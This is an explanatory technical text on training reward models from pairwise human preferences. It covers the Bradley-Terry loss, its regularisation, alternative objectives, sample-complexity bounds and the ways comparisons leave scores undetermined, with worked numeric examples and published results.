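*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this an implicit form of hard-example mining, because pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly hardly affect its parameters. The drawback is that mislabeled pairs get the same emphasis as hard examples. If the reward model correctly scores one response 3 points above another but the annotator clicked the wrong one, that pair gets about twenty times the weight it would have had with the right label.

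When several people judge the same pair, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability of each response equals the share of people who chose it. If seven out of ten prefer A, the best score gap is about 0.85, since $\sigma(0.85) \approx 0.7$. More generally, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed choices and the predicted ones (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). But most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, so the observed share for the chosen response is 100%, which no finite gap can match.

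*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that the loss assumes an annotator perceives each response's true score with a personal error and picks the response that seems better. The loss also assumes that the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the same argument gives Thurstone's 1927 model, whose curve has nearly the same shape.

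### A linear head on frozen embeddings

With a linear head, subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant $b$ and leaves the gap $\Delta_i = w \cdot z_i$, where $z_i$ is the embedding of the chosen response minus the embedding of the rejected one. If the backbone is frozen, the $z_i$ are fixed, and minimising the loss is *logistic regression*, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from measurements. Sun and colleagues trace this approach to Springall, who in 1973 replaced the separate Bradley-Terry strengths with a linear combination of features.

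To work one step by hand, suppose response A has the embedding (2, 1), response B has the embedding (1, 3), the weights are (0.5, −0.1), and a person prefers A.

1. A scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 and B scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2, so the gap is 0.7.
2. The predicted probability of the person's choice is $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$, and the loss is $-\log 0.668 = 0.403$.
3. The difference between the embeddings is (1, −2), and the pair's weight is 1 − 0.668 = 0.332. The gradient is therefore (−0.332, 0.664).
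4. A step of size 1 against the gradient gives the weights (0.832, −0.764). The gap is now 2.36, the probability 0.914 and the loss 0.09.

The weight on the second number fell most because the embeddings differ most in that position. The step also changes the score of every other response whose embedding is nonzero in those positions, which is how a linear head generalises from the pairs people judged to pairs they didn't.

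The matrix of second derivatives shows why this problem is easy:

$$\nabla^2 L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma(\Delta_i)\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\bigr)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

Every term is a positive number times $z_i z_i^\top$, so the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. This makes it *convex*, and gradient descent with suitably small steps therefore approaches the lowest possible loss from any starting weights. The best weights may not be unique, because the loss is flat in any direction in which no two compared embeddings differ.

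### When the backbone trains too

The loss is no longer convex when two layers of trainable weights multiply each other. For example, if the backbone is a single weight $u$ and the head is a single weight $v$, the gap is $v \cdot u$. Both $v = u = 1$ and $v = u = -1$ give a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.313. At their midpoint, $v = u = 0$, the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.693, but a convex function can never be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient at the midpoint is also zero, so training that starts exactly there never changes the weights. An MLP head makes the loss non-convex even when the backbone is frozen.

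In a real network, the result therefore depends on the head's initial values, the order of the data and the learning rate. Two runs can reach the same training loss but score unfamiliar responses differently, as in the feature distortion example.

A trainable backbone can also memorise individual comparisons. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. InstructGPT's rankings made the problem worse, because a ranking of nine responses puts each response into eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled those pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted. They fixed this by keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same training batch and averaging their losses, which also stops prompts with long rankings from dominating the loss.

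Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, measured the effect in reward models of 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters. They used conversations from HH-RLHF but replaced the human labels with choices simulated by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to a six-billion-parameter reward model's scores. With the ordinary loss, the error on held-out data started to rise after one or two passes through the training data. The simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the rise can't be due to preferences that the model fails to describe. The held-out loss can worsen while pairwise accuracy stays the same, because doubling a large score gap on a wrongly ranked pair nearly doubles its loss but doesn't change which response ranks higher.

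### Separable data and growing weights

A dataset is *separable* if some setting of the weights ranks every pair correctly. The loss on such a dataset has no minimum. With a linear head, doubling those weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss further, so training never converges. The worked example is separable because it has only one comparison. Its gap keeps growing, though more and more slowly. The second step takes it from 2.36 to 2.79, and it reaches about 8.5 after a thousand steps and about 15.4 after a million.

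Small datasets are often separable. With 2,048 features, a linear head can separate any 2,048 comparisons whose difference vectors are linearly independent, because some weight vector gives every pair a gap of exactly 1. With many more comparisons, contradictory choices usually prevent this, though a backbone with billions of trainable weights may still fit nearly all the comparisons.

Scaling up the weights doesn't change any ranking, but it pushes the predicted probabilities far too close to 0 or 1 and inflates the scores relative to the KL penalty that is meant to restrain the policy. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the ranking is also wrong. Three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and each has its own adjustable score. People compare the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison.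 If it does, the loss keeps falling as its score rises without limit, and a policy trained on the scores ends up choosing the third response over the best one.

#### Weight penalties and early stopping

A weight penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss. Beyond some length, making $w$ longer raises the penalty by more than it lowers the rest of the loss. In the worked example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the gap settles at about 2.8. For a linear head, the penalised loss has exactly one minimum, whether or not the data are separable.

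Early stopping works by ending training before the weights can grow large. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all responses start with equal scores, one gradient step makes each score proportional to the response's wins minus its losses. In their example, the best response would typically have around 460 more wins than losses, while the third has at most one more, so a single lucky comparison can't give it the highest score. But the rule is crude, because it would rank a response that won 60 of 100 comparisons above one that won all ten of its own.

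#### Softer labels

*Label smoothing* replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, $1-\varepsilon$. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\Delta$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the gap. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this sum is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the predicted probability is 0.9. *GRAM* (2025) derives a similar equivalence for a generative reward model, which judges by writing text. Ordinary smoothing raised the model's accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% in one evaluation and from 82.1% to 82.5% in another, while the paper's own variant reached 70.6% and 83.6%.

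Label smoothing treats all pairs alike, although some labels are more reliable than others. Zhu and colleagues instead update the labels during training. After each pass, they replace every label with a weighted average of its old value and the model's current prediction. When many comparisons support a choice, the scores fit it before the label changes much, but when only one does, the label drifts towards 50% before the scores change much. In experiments on simulated HH-RLHF labels, the held-out loss fell and then levelled off. A policy trained against the resulting reward model kept improving, whereas one trained against a reward model fitted to ordinary labels got worse after a few thousand steps. Training must still be stopped in time because, according to the researchers' analysis, the labels and scores both stop changing only when every label is 50% and all scores are equal.

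### Using the strength of a preference

Annotators often record how much better the chosen response is, and the standard loss discards that information. Llama 2, a 2023 language model from Meta, used a *margin* $m$ in its reward model's loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

In Lambert's illustration, responses rated 5 and 2 have a margin of 3. With that margin, the pair in the worked example, whose scores differ by 0.7, would have a weight of 0.91 in the gradient instead of 0.33. Using the difference in ratings as the margin assumes that one rating point corresponds to one unit of score. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

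A *scaled* loss multiplies each pair's ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, as though people had made the stronger choices several times. It assumes that strong preferences should have more influence, but it doesn't set a particular gap between the two responses' scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared these losses on a dataset that had both preferences and ratings. The scaled loss scored 92.7% on RewardBench, higher than the ordinary loss (91.5%) and the margin loss. Because of that result, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the scaled loss for its own reward models, which were built on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

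The same dataset allowed a test of *regression*, which trains the model to predict the rating a person gave each response rather than to compare responses. Regression relies on ratings meaning the same thing across annotators and prompts, a consistency that Ziegler and colleagues had found hard to achieve. It still worked here, scoring 93.0% on RewardBench. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss scored 93.7%, higher than either method alone. These differences are small and come from one benchmark, but they suggest that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information, which is a reason to use both when both are available.

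*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that such adjustments are arbitrary. Somebody picks the margin, scaling factor or soft target, such as 0.65 for a slight preference and 0.95 for a strong one, without explaining how people decide what to call "slightly better". The paper proposes *ordinal regression*, a statistical method for ordered categories. The usual form assumes that the annotator perceives the score gap with some error, and that thresholds divide the range of possible gaps into categories such as "slightly better" and "much better". Training fits these thresholds together with the scores, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

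*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each possible rating of a response, using the language model's output layer in place of a scalar head. The probability that response A beats response B is the probability that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn independently for B. Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 3, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for A and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for B. Then A wins with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.57, B wins with probability 0.13, and they tie with probability 0.30. If the two ratings instead follow continuous Gumbel distributions with equal, fixed spread, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

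The predicted distribution over ratings can have two peaks, which could represent a response that some annotators love and others hate. Training still pushes probability towards the top rating for chosen responses and the bottom rating for rejected ones, though the scores can't leave the scale. The version with a 32-billion-parameter backbone averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model that DeepSeek trained. The backbones also differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. The Bradley-Terry model scored higher on two of the benchmarks, with 68.3% against 63.9% on one, and much lower on another, with 57.9% against 75.6%.

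### Classification instead of comparison

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs to predict choice probabilities. To pick the best of several responses, it only has to rank them correctly, a property they call *order consistency*. Any increasing transformation of the true scores has this property. The argument fits best-of-n sampling well but is weaker for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of a score gap determines how far the policy may drift from the reference model to gain the higher score.

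They also prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with noisy annotators will mostly agree with the true order. The theorem guarantees the right order on close to 80% of pairs only if annotators are right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

If only the order of the scores matters, a simpler objective is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison. Each comparison becomes two separate examples, with the chosen response labeled "won" and the rejected one labeled "lost". The score is the classifier's output before the logistic function. The classifier estimates the chance that a response wins against a typical opponent, and any standard classification software can fit it, including software for decision trees. However, the labels don't account for the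 opponent's quality, so a good response that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a bad response that lost to a mediocre one.

Sun and colleagues compared the objectives in more than 12,000 runs. They took responses to the Helpful and Harmless prompts from six language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers) and used existing reward models as annotators. They varied the number of labelled pairs from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 38%. All the new reward models took fixed embeddings as input. The researchers trained an MLP with the Bradley-Terry loss, and either an MLP or LightGBM's decision trees with the classification objective. They evaluated each new reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses and measuring how much this improved the annotating model's score.

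Classification usually did better than the Bradley-Terry loss, whatever the number of labelled pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is surprising because the simulated annotators chose between responses with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The advantage must come from how limited, noisy data affects the two objectives, but the experiments don't identify the mechanism. Estimates put the noise in human preference data at 20 to 30%, within the range where classification did better. Because the experiments used no trainable backbone and no human labels, they justify trying a classifier on stored embeddings, where it takes very little compute, but not replacing the standard loss in full fine-tuning.

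### How many comparisons are enough

Bradley and Terry's method was meant for a few competitors who meet often. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots, is such a case, with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ unrelated scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. Sun and colleagues point out that reward models can use fewer only because they compute scores from embeddings, so a comparison between two responses also informs the scores of similar ones.

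For a linear head, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound on the remaining error. They assume that the true scores are a linear function of $d$ fixed features and that training keeps the weight vector's length below a limit $B$, which also rules out unlimited growth on separable data. If no embedding is longer than $L$ and the compared embeddings differ in every direction, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

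$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i \bigl((\hat w - w^*)\cdot z_i\bigr)^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}}$$

The left side is the typical error in the score gap across the compared pairs, $w^*$ is the true weight vector, $\hat w$ is the fitted one and $C$ is a constant. Squaring both sides gives the $d/n$ rate that Yao and colleagues build on. The bound also depends on $\gamma$, which shrinks quickly as larger scores become possible. When $LB$ rises from 1 to 5, $\gamma$ falls from about 0.2 to below 0.007, and the same guarantee takes about 875 times as many comparisons. The bound may be pessimistic, but large gaps are hard to measure from choices. People choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.97% of the time when it is 8, so it takes hundreds of comparisons to tell these gaps apart. Comparing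 responses of similar quality gives more information about the size of the gap.

The same paper shows that splitting a ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, still leads to the right weights as the data grow. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking at once gives estimates with lower variance in large samples. Fitting the whole ranking uses the *Plackett-Luce model*, in which people pick the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$.

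A small average error in the scores doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which picking the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in true score on average, however large the number of comparisons $n$ is. A policy that picks the highest score tends to choose responses whose scores are too high by accident, and scores are least reliable for responses that people rarely compared. Subtracting a measure of uncertainty from each score fixes the problem in this example, and the loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a rough substitute because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

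Real preferences need not be linear in the embedding. Sun and colleagues prove a bound for an MLP head on frozen embeddings that assumes only that the true score changes smoothly with the embedding and that near-certain choices are rare. It also requires training to come close to the lowest possible loss, which the lack of convexity makes hard to ensure. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks like

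$$n^{-k/(k+d)}$$

where $k$ is larger for smoother scores and for data with fewer near-certain choices. With $k = 4$ and four features, halving this term takes four times as many comparisons. With $k = 4$ and the 2,048 features of Gemma-2B, it takes $2^{513}$ times as many, a number with 155 digits. The theorem thus shows that an MLP head converges eventually but says nothing useful about datasets of realistic size. In practice MLP heads learn from a few thousand comparisons, probably because embeddings of meaningful text occupy a region with far fewer dimensions than 2,048, as Zhu and colleagues also suppose. A bound that used this lower dimension could be much closer to what developers observe.

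## What pairwise choices leave undetermined

Two reward models can fit every comparison in a dataset equally well and still score responses differently. A quantity is *identifiable* if no other value would explain the comparisons equally well. The scores are not identifiable under the Bradley-Terry loss. Some of the differences the loss allows only change the units of the scores, but others change how a reward model ranks text that nobody compared.

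### A separate zero for every prompt

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount $C(x)$ to all the scores for prompt $x$ leaves the gap between them unchanged:

$$\bigl[r(x,y^+)+C(x)\bigr]-\bigl[r(x,y^-)+C(x)\bigr]=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)$$

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a chemistry question 5 and 3, and two poems written for another prompt −1 and −3. A second model that gives the chemistry answers the same scores but scores the poems 9 and 7 predicts the same choices and has the same loss, because both depend only on the gap between scores for the same prompt. The comparisons therefore don't show whether the chemistry answers are better or worse than the poems.

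This makes no difference when choosing among responses to one prompt. It does matter to a developer who discards every response with a score below zero, or who compares average scores on two different sets of prompts. It also matters when combining reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median or minimum of several models' scores means nothing if each model has its own offset for each prompt. They centre the scores by adding a small penalty to the loss:

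$$\eta\,\bigl(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\bigr)^2$$

For a pair with a gap of 2, the centring penalty is zero when the scores are 1 and −1, so it fixes the offset without shrinking the gap. But the zero point of the scores is only a convention. Two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another will both be centred on zero. A centred score measures how good a response is relative to the ones annotators happened to see for that prompt.

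The developer can give a score of zero a clearer meaning by picking one fixed reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ to each prompt and using $r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$ as the score. The subtraction cancels the offset exactly, so zero means "as good as the reference". This requires one more pass through the network per prompt, and a single cutoff for all prompts makes sense only if the references are about equally good.

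With comparisons across prompts, the offsets can be estimated from data instead of set by convention. If a person compares a response to $x_1$ with a response to $x_2$, the difference in reward includes $C(x_1)-C(x_2)$, which no longer cancels. Enough such comparisons leave only one free constant for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt, because a reward model that takes embeddings as input can learn from any pair. They argue that cross-prompt pairs make better training data, and they tested them experimentally.

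However, those experiments used existing reward models as annotators, and software can compare any two scores, even for responses to different prompts. If the annotating models had learned from same-prompt comparisons, the offsets between their scores for different prompts were arbitrary, and a new reward model would learn those offsets. Human annotators would have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof, and their answers might depend on which prompt they found more interesting.

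### A scale set by annotator noise

If the noise in annotators' impressions of the responses has scale $b$, the chance of preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{b}\right)$$

Doubling both every score and the annotators' noise $b$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The usual formula sets $b=1$, so the scores come out in units of the annotators' noise. If two responses' true scores differ by 2, careful annotators with $b=1$ choose the better one 88% of the time, and careless annotators with $b=4$ choose it 62% of the time. A reward model fitted to the careless annotators' choices gives these responses a gap of 0.5.

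Noise can vary by topic within one dataset. People may recognise the correct sum almost every time but waver between two jokes. The reward model then learns larger reward gaps for arithmetic than for humour, even if people care just as much about good jokes. Choices alone cannot show whether people care little about a difference or have trouble judging it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to preference data but does not treat it as an estimate of annotation noise, because disagreement can also come from unclear tasks or legitimate differences in taste.

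Evidence about the strength of each preference can help. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Annotators differ in speed, so the method compares times only within a group, such as the choices of one annotator. It sorts the group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones a larger gap in reward between the two responses. The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, with comparisons as the items and their gaps as the scores. A dummy item with a gap of zero is always ranked last, which pushes every real gap above zero.

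For example, a group might contain one fast and one slow comparison. If the reward model predicts a reward gap of 2 for the fast one and 0.5 for the slow one, the observed ranking has a probability of 0.46. If the gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 0.14, but the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same. When a group contains only one comparison, the ranking loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix comparisons that have response times with ones that don't.

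On simulated data, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the times. The simulation assumed a link between response speed and preference strength, which may be weaker for real annotators, who also need longer to read long responses. Grouping comparisons by text complexity could reduce this problem. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of comparisons identify the scores up to a linear transformation. The zero and unit of the scores are therefore still arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between scores no longer depend entirely on the assumed noise.

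### Responses that no chain of comparisons connects

Suppose people compare response A with B and response C with D, all for one prompt, and each response has its own adjustable score. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change the score difference within either pair, so these comparisons don't determine whether A is better than C. A single comparison between B and C would link the two pairs, allowing all four scores to be compared.

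Most preference datasets consist largely of isolated pairs of responses, so a reward model has to relate responses from different pairs through their embeddings. How well this works depends on whether the compared responses differ in the features that matter for new text.

When each response has its own score, the standard measure of how well the comparisons connect the responses is the *Fiedler value*. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix of a graph in which each response is a point and each comparison is a line. The value is zero if the graph is in separate pieces, and it grows as the graph becomes harder to split. It is 0 for the two isolated pairs, about 0.59 once someone compares B with C, and 4 if people compare all six pairs.

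In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) extend this idea to any reward model design. For any two reward models that the design can express, they compute the ratio of how much the models' score gaps differ on the compared pairs to how much their scores differ on the text where developers will use them. *Connectivity* is the lowest such ratio. If it is low, two reward models can nearly agree on all the training comparisons and still disagree widely in use. They prove an error bound that is inversely proportional to connectivity.

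They computed this measure for linear heads on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each head learned from 10,000 comparisons in one of four datasets, and the team tested all of them on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and responses:

| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (×10⁻⁴) | Average gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0 |
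| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2 |

The two datasets with low connectivity gave the least accurate models, even though their gaps were larger than SHP's. But connectivity does not correctly rank the datasets within either half of the table. SHP has higher connectivity than UltraFeedback but lower accuracy, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its smaller gaps. Four datasets are also too few to rule out the simpler explanation that HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF resemble the test data less because they concentrate on safety. Still, a developer can compute connectivity before paying for more labels, and a very low value is a useful warning.

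### Directions the comparisons never test

For a linear head on frozen features, connectivity depends on the direction of embedding space in which the compared responses differ least. If they don't differ at all in some direction, the comparisons carry no information about it. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the difference vectors $z_i$, so gradient descent from starting weights $w_0$ always ends at

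$$w = w_0 + \sum_i a_i z_i$$

for some numbers $a_i$. Any part of $w_0$ that is perpendicular to all the $z_i$ keeps its random starting value.

For example, a reward model's head might use two features, one that measures correctness and one that is 1 for a response in Spanish and 0 for one in English. If the two responses in every training pair share a language, the second feature never differs between them, so its weight stays at its random initial value, say 0.3. The reward model then scores a Spanish response 0.3 higher than an equally correct English response to the same prompt. The arbitrary offset for each prompt can arise in the same way, since a feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in every comparison.

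When there are more comparisons than features, the compared responses usually differ at least slightly in every direction. Gradient descent corrects the weights in each direction at a rate roughly proportional to the average squared difference there, so where the differences are small, training can stop long before the starting values fade. Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, can also move the weights in directions where the responses don't differ, but the comparisons provide no evidence about where those weights should go.

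A weight penalty removes the dependence on the seed. When the weights move in an untested direction, the penalty is the only term in the loss that changes, so it pulls them to zero in that direction. With plain gradient descent, starting the head at zero has the same effect. Zero is a sensible default because it makes the reward model ignore features that nobody tested. But it assumes those features don't affect people's preferences, which is probably wrong in the example, because someone who writes in English usually wants an answer in English.

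### Features and weights that trade off

Training the backbone adds another ambiguity, because the features can now change along with the head. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(M^{-\top}w)\cdot(Mh)=w\cdot h$$

If the backbone doubles the first number in every embedding and the head halves its first weight, every text gets the same score as before, so no ranking changes.

Different combinations of backbone and head can produce the same scores, which limits what developers can learn from the weights. A large weight on one number in the embedding doesn't show that the corresponding feature matters, and comparing the heads of two separately trained models number by number is pointless. A penalty on only the head's squared weights is also less effective, because if the backbone multiplies every embedding by 10 and the head's weights shrink to a tenth, the penalty falls to a hundredth of its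 value while the scores stay the same. If the backbone is trainable, a developer who wants to limit the gaps between scores has to penalise the backbone's weights too, or penalise the gaps directly.

### Equal accuracy, different scores

When the backbone is trainable, the comparisons also don't determine which features the reward model learns. Eisenstein and colleagues call this *underspecification*, meaning that the training procedure gives reliable results on familiar data but variable results elsewhere.

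One team pretrained five copies of T5, an older family of Google language models, from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For models with three billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

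In best-of-n sampling with 16 candidates, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time, on both tasks and at all three sizes. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed with the one that picked the winner also gave it higher scores than the others did. Since every model was trained on the same comparisons, the disagreement must come partly from features the backbone learned in pretraining. Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

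Averaging the scores of five reward models worked better than using a single model, and it worked better still when the five had different pretraining seeds. But averaging only cancels errors that the models don't share. All the models trained on helpfulness gave high scores to similar formulaic answers, so the average did too. Agreement between models with different seeds therefore doesn't prove that the comparisons determined the score.

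Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that even linear heads on a single backbone disagreed. They partly trained a reward model on Gemma-2B-IT, froze the backbone, attached nine more heads and trained all ten on the same data. They then scored the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench. The variance across the ten scores averaged more than 4 in each part, or a standard deviation of about 2. The gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

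Banerjee and colleagues attribute the spread to limited data and randomness in training. Their training settings suggest, more specifically, that much of it may be left over from the heads' random starting weights. The loss for a linear head on a frozen backbone is convex, so with enough training the ten heads should agree in every direction that the comparisons test. These heads had only 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 with AdamW, a variant of Adam that typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. Each weight could therefore move by only about 0.02 in total, and common software defaults draw the starting weights of a head this size from a range of similar width. Training the heads for longer would test this explanation with little extra compute, and would leave only the disagreement that reflects gaps in the data.

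### What fitting recovers when the assumption is false

The ambiguities so far remain even if people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The model requires the odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If B also beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. Real choices may not follow this rule, even when nobody's preferences form a cycle.

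Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in that case, minimising the loss still minimises the average KL divergence from the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, fitting therefore recovers the closest Bradley-Terry model by this measure. Which model is closest depends on which pairs the developer collected.

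Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C also only 80% of the time. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit predicts 73% for A over B and for B over C, and 87% for A over C. If they compare A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the predictions become 68% and 81%. The fitted scores therefore depend on how often each pair is compared, even when people's preferences stay the same.

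To check the theorem, Pukdee and colleagues took artificial preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry model and altered them so that they no longer followed it but had the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error relative to those scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. But even the best-fitting scores could not reproduce the altered preferences, so the average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for the unaltered preferences.

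The same paper describes a way of collecting data that guarantees the assumption. If the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt come independently from two different distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and the score is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

A developer can make the chosen and rejected responses independent by using one language model to write good responses and another to write bad ones. A response that the good model is three times as likely to write as the bad model gets a score of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The score then measures which model probably wrote the response, which matches quality only if the two models differ in nothing else. Creating the chosen response by editing the rejected one makes the two dependent, so the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for such data.

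### Disagreement with several explanations

Preference datasets usually pool the choices of many people, and the mix of people is not identifiable from one pairwise choice each. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof. Let half the annotators have the weight vector $\beta$ and the other half the exact opposite, $-\beta$. For two responses whose embeddings differ by $z$, the overall chance of choosing the first is

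$$\tfrac12\sigma(\beta\cdot z)+\tfrac12\sigma(-\beta\cdot z)=\tfrac12$$

because $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$. The result is the same for every pair and for every $\beta$, so two fiercely opposed camps look just like a population in which nobody cares. Less even splits have doubles too. If 70% of people have weights $\beta$ and 30% have $-\beta$, their choices match those of a population in which 40% have weights $\beta$ and 60% choose at random.

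Choices among three responses can tell these populations apart. Suppose one camp scores responses A, B and C as 2, 0 and −2, and the opposing camp scores them as −2, 0 and 2. Under the Plackett-Luce model, A and C each get 44% of first choices and B gets 12%. If everyone is indifferent, each response gets a third. B gets a smaller share in the divided population because neither camp scores it highest.

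Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 result from econometrics to show that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights. The result assumes that scores are linear in known features, that those features vary enough, that the distribution of weights doesn't have very heavy tails, and that annotators' tastes are unrelated to the responses they see. One choice per person is enough if there are unlimited people. Ouyang and colleagues' rankings of four to nine responses therefore contained information about the mix of annotators, but fitting one score to separate pairs discards it. Many pairwise choices from the same person can also reveal that person's weights, but this takes at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are features, or 2,048 for a linear head on Gemma-2B.

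Researchers compared choices between two options with choices among three in an experiment with limited data from simulated annotators. The annotators had three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and each annotator made a single choice. The researchers trained a set of policies on these choices, aiming for one policy per type. For the two opposite types, accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% with two options, and 58.4% for both with three. For the remaining type, it fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training with the types known gave 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposite types, so adding a third option recovered only part of the accuracy lost by not knowing them.

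*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous choices cannot determine even the average reward across users. If 70% of people prefer A by a reward gap of 1 and 30% prefer B by a gap of 5, B is ahead by 0.8 on average. But people choose A 51% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model puts A slightly ahead. The choices barely reflect how strong the minority's preference is, because people who already choose B almost every time cannot choose it much more often.

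Annotators may also disagree for reasons unrelated to what type of people they are. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a question on which annotators split 50–50. Perhaps everyone is unsure and would answer differently on another day, two camps hold firm opposite views, or nobody has a preference and the form forces them to pick. Anonymous forced choices are identical in all three cases, although a developer would want to average out the noise in the first, personalise the model in the second, and let people abstain or ask them for more detail in the third.

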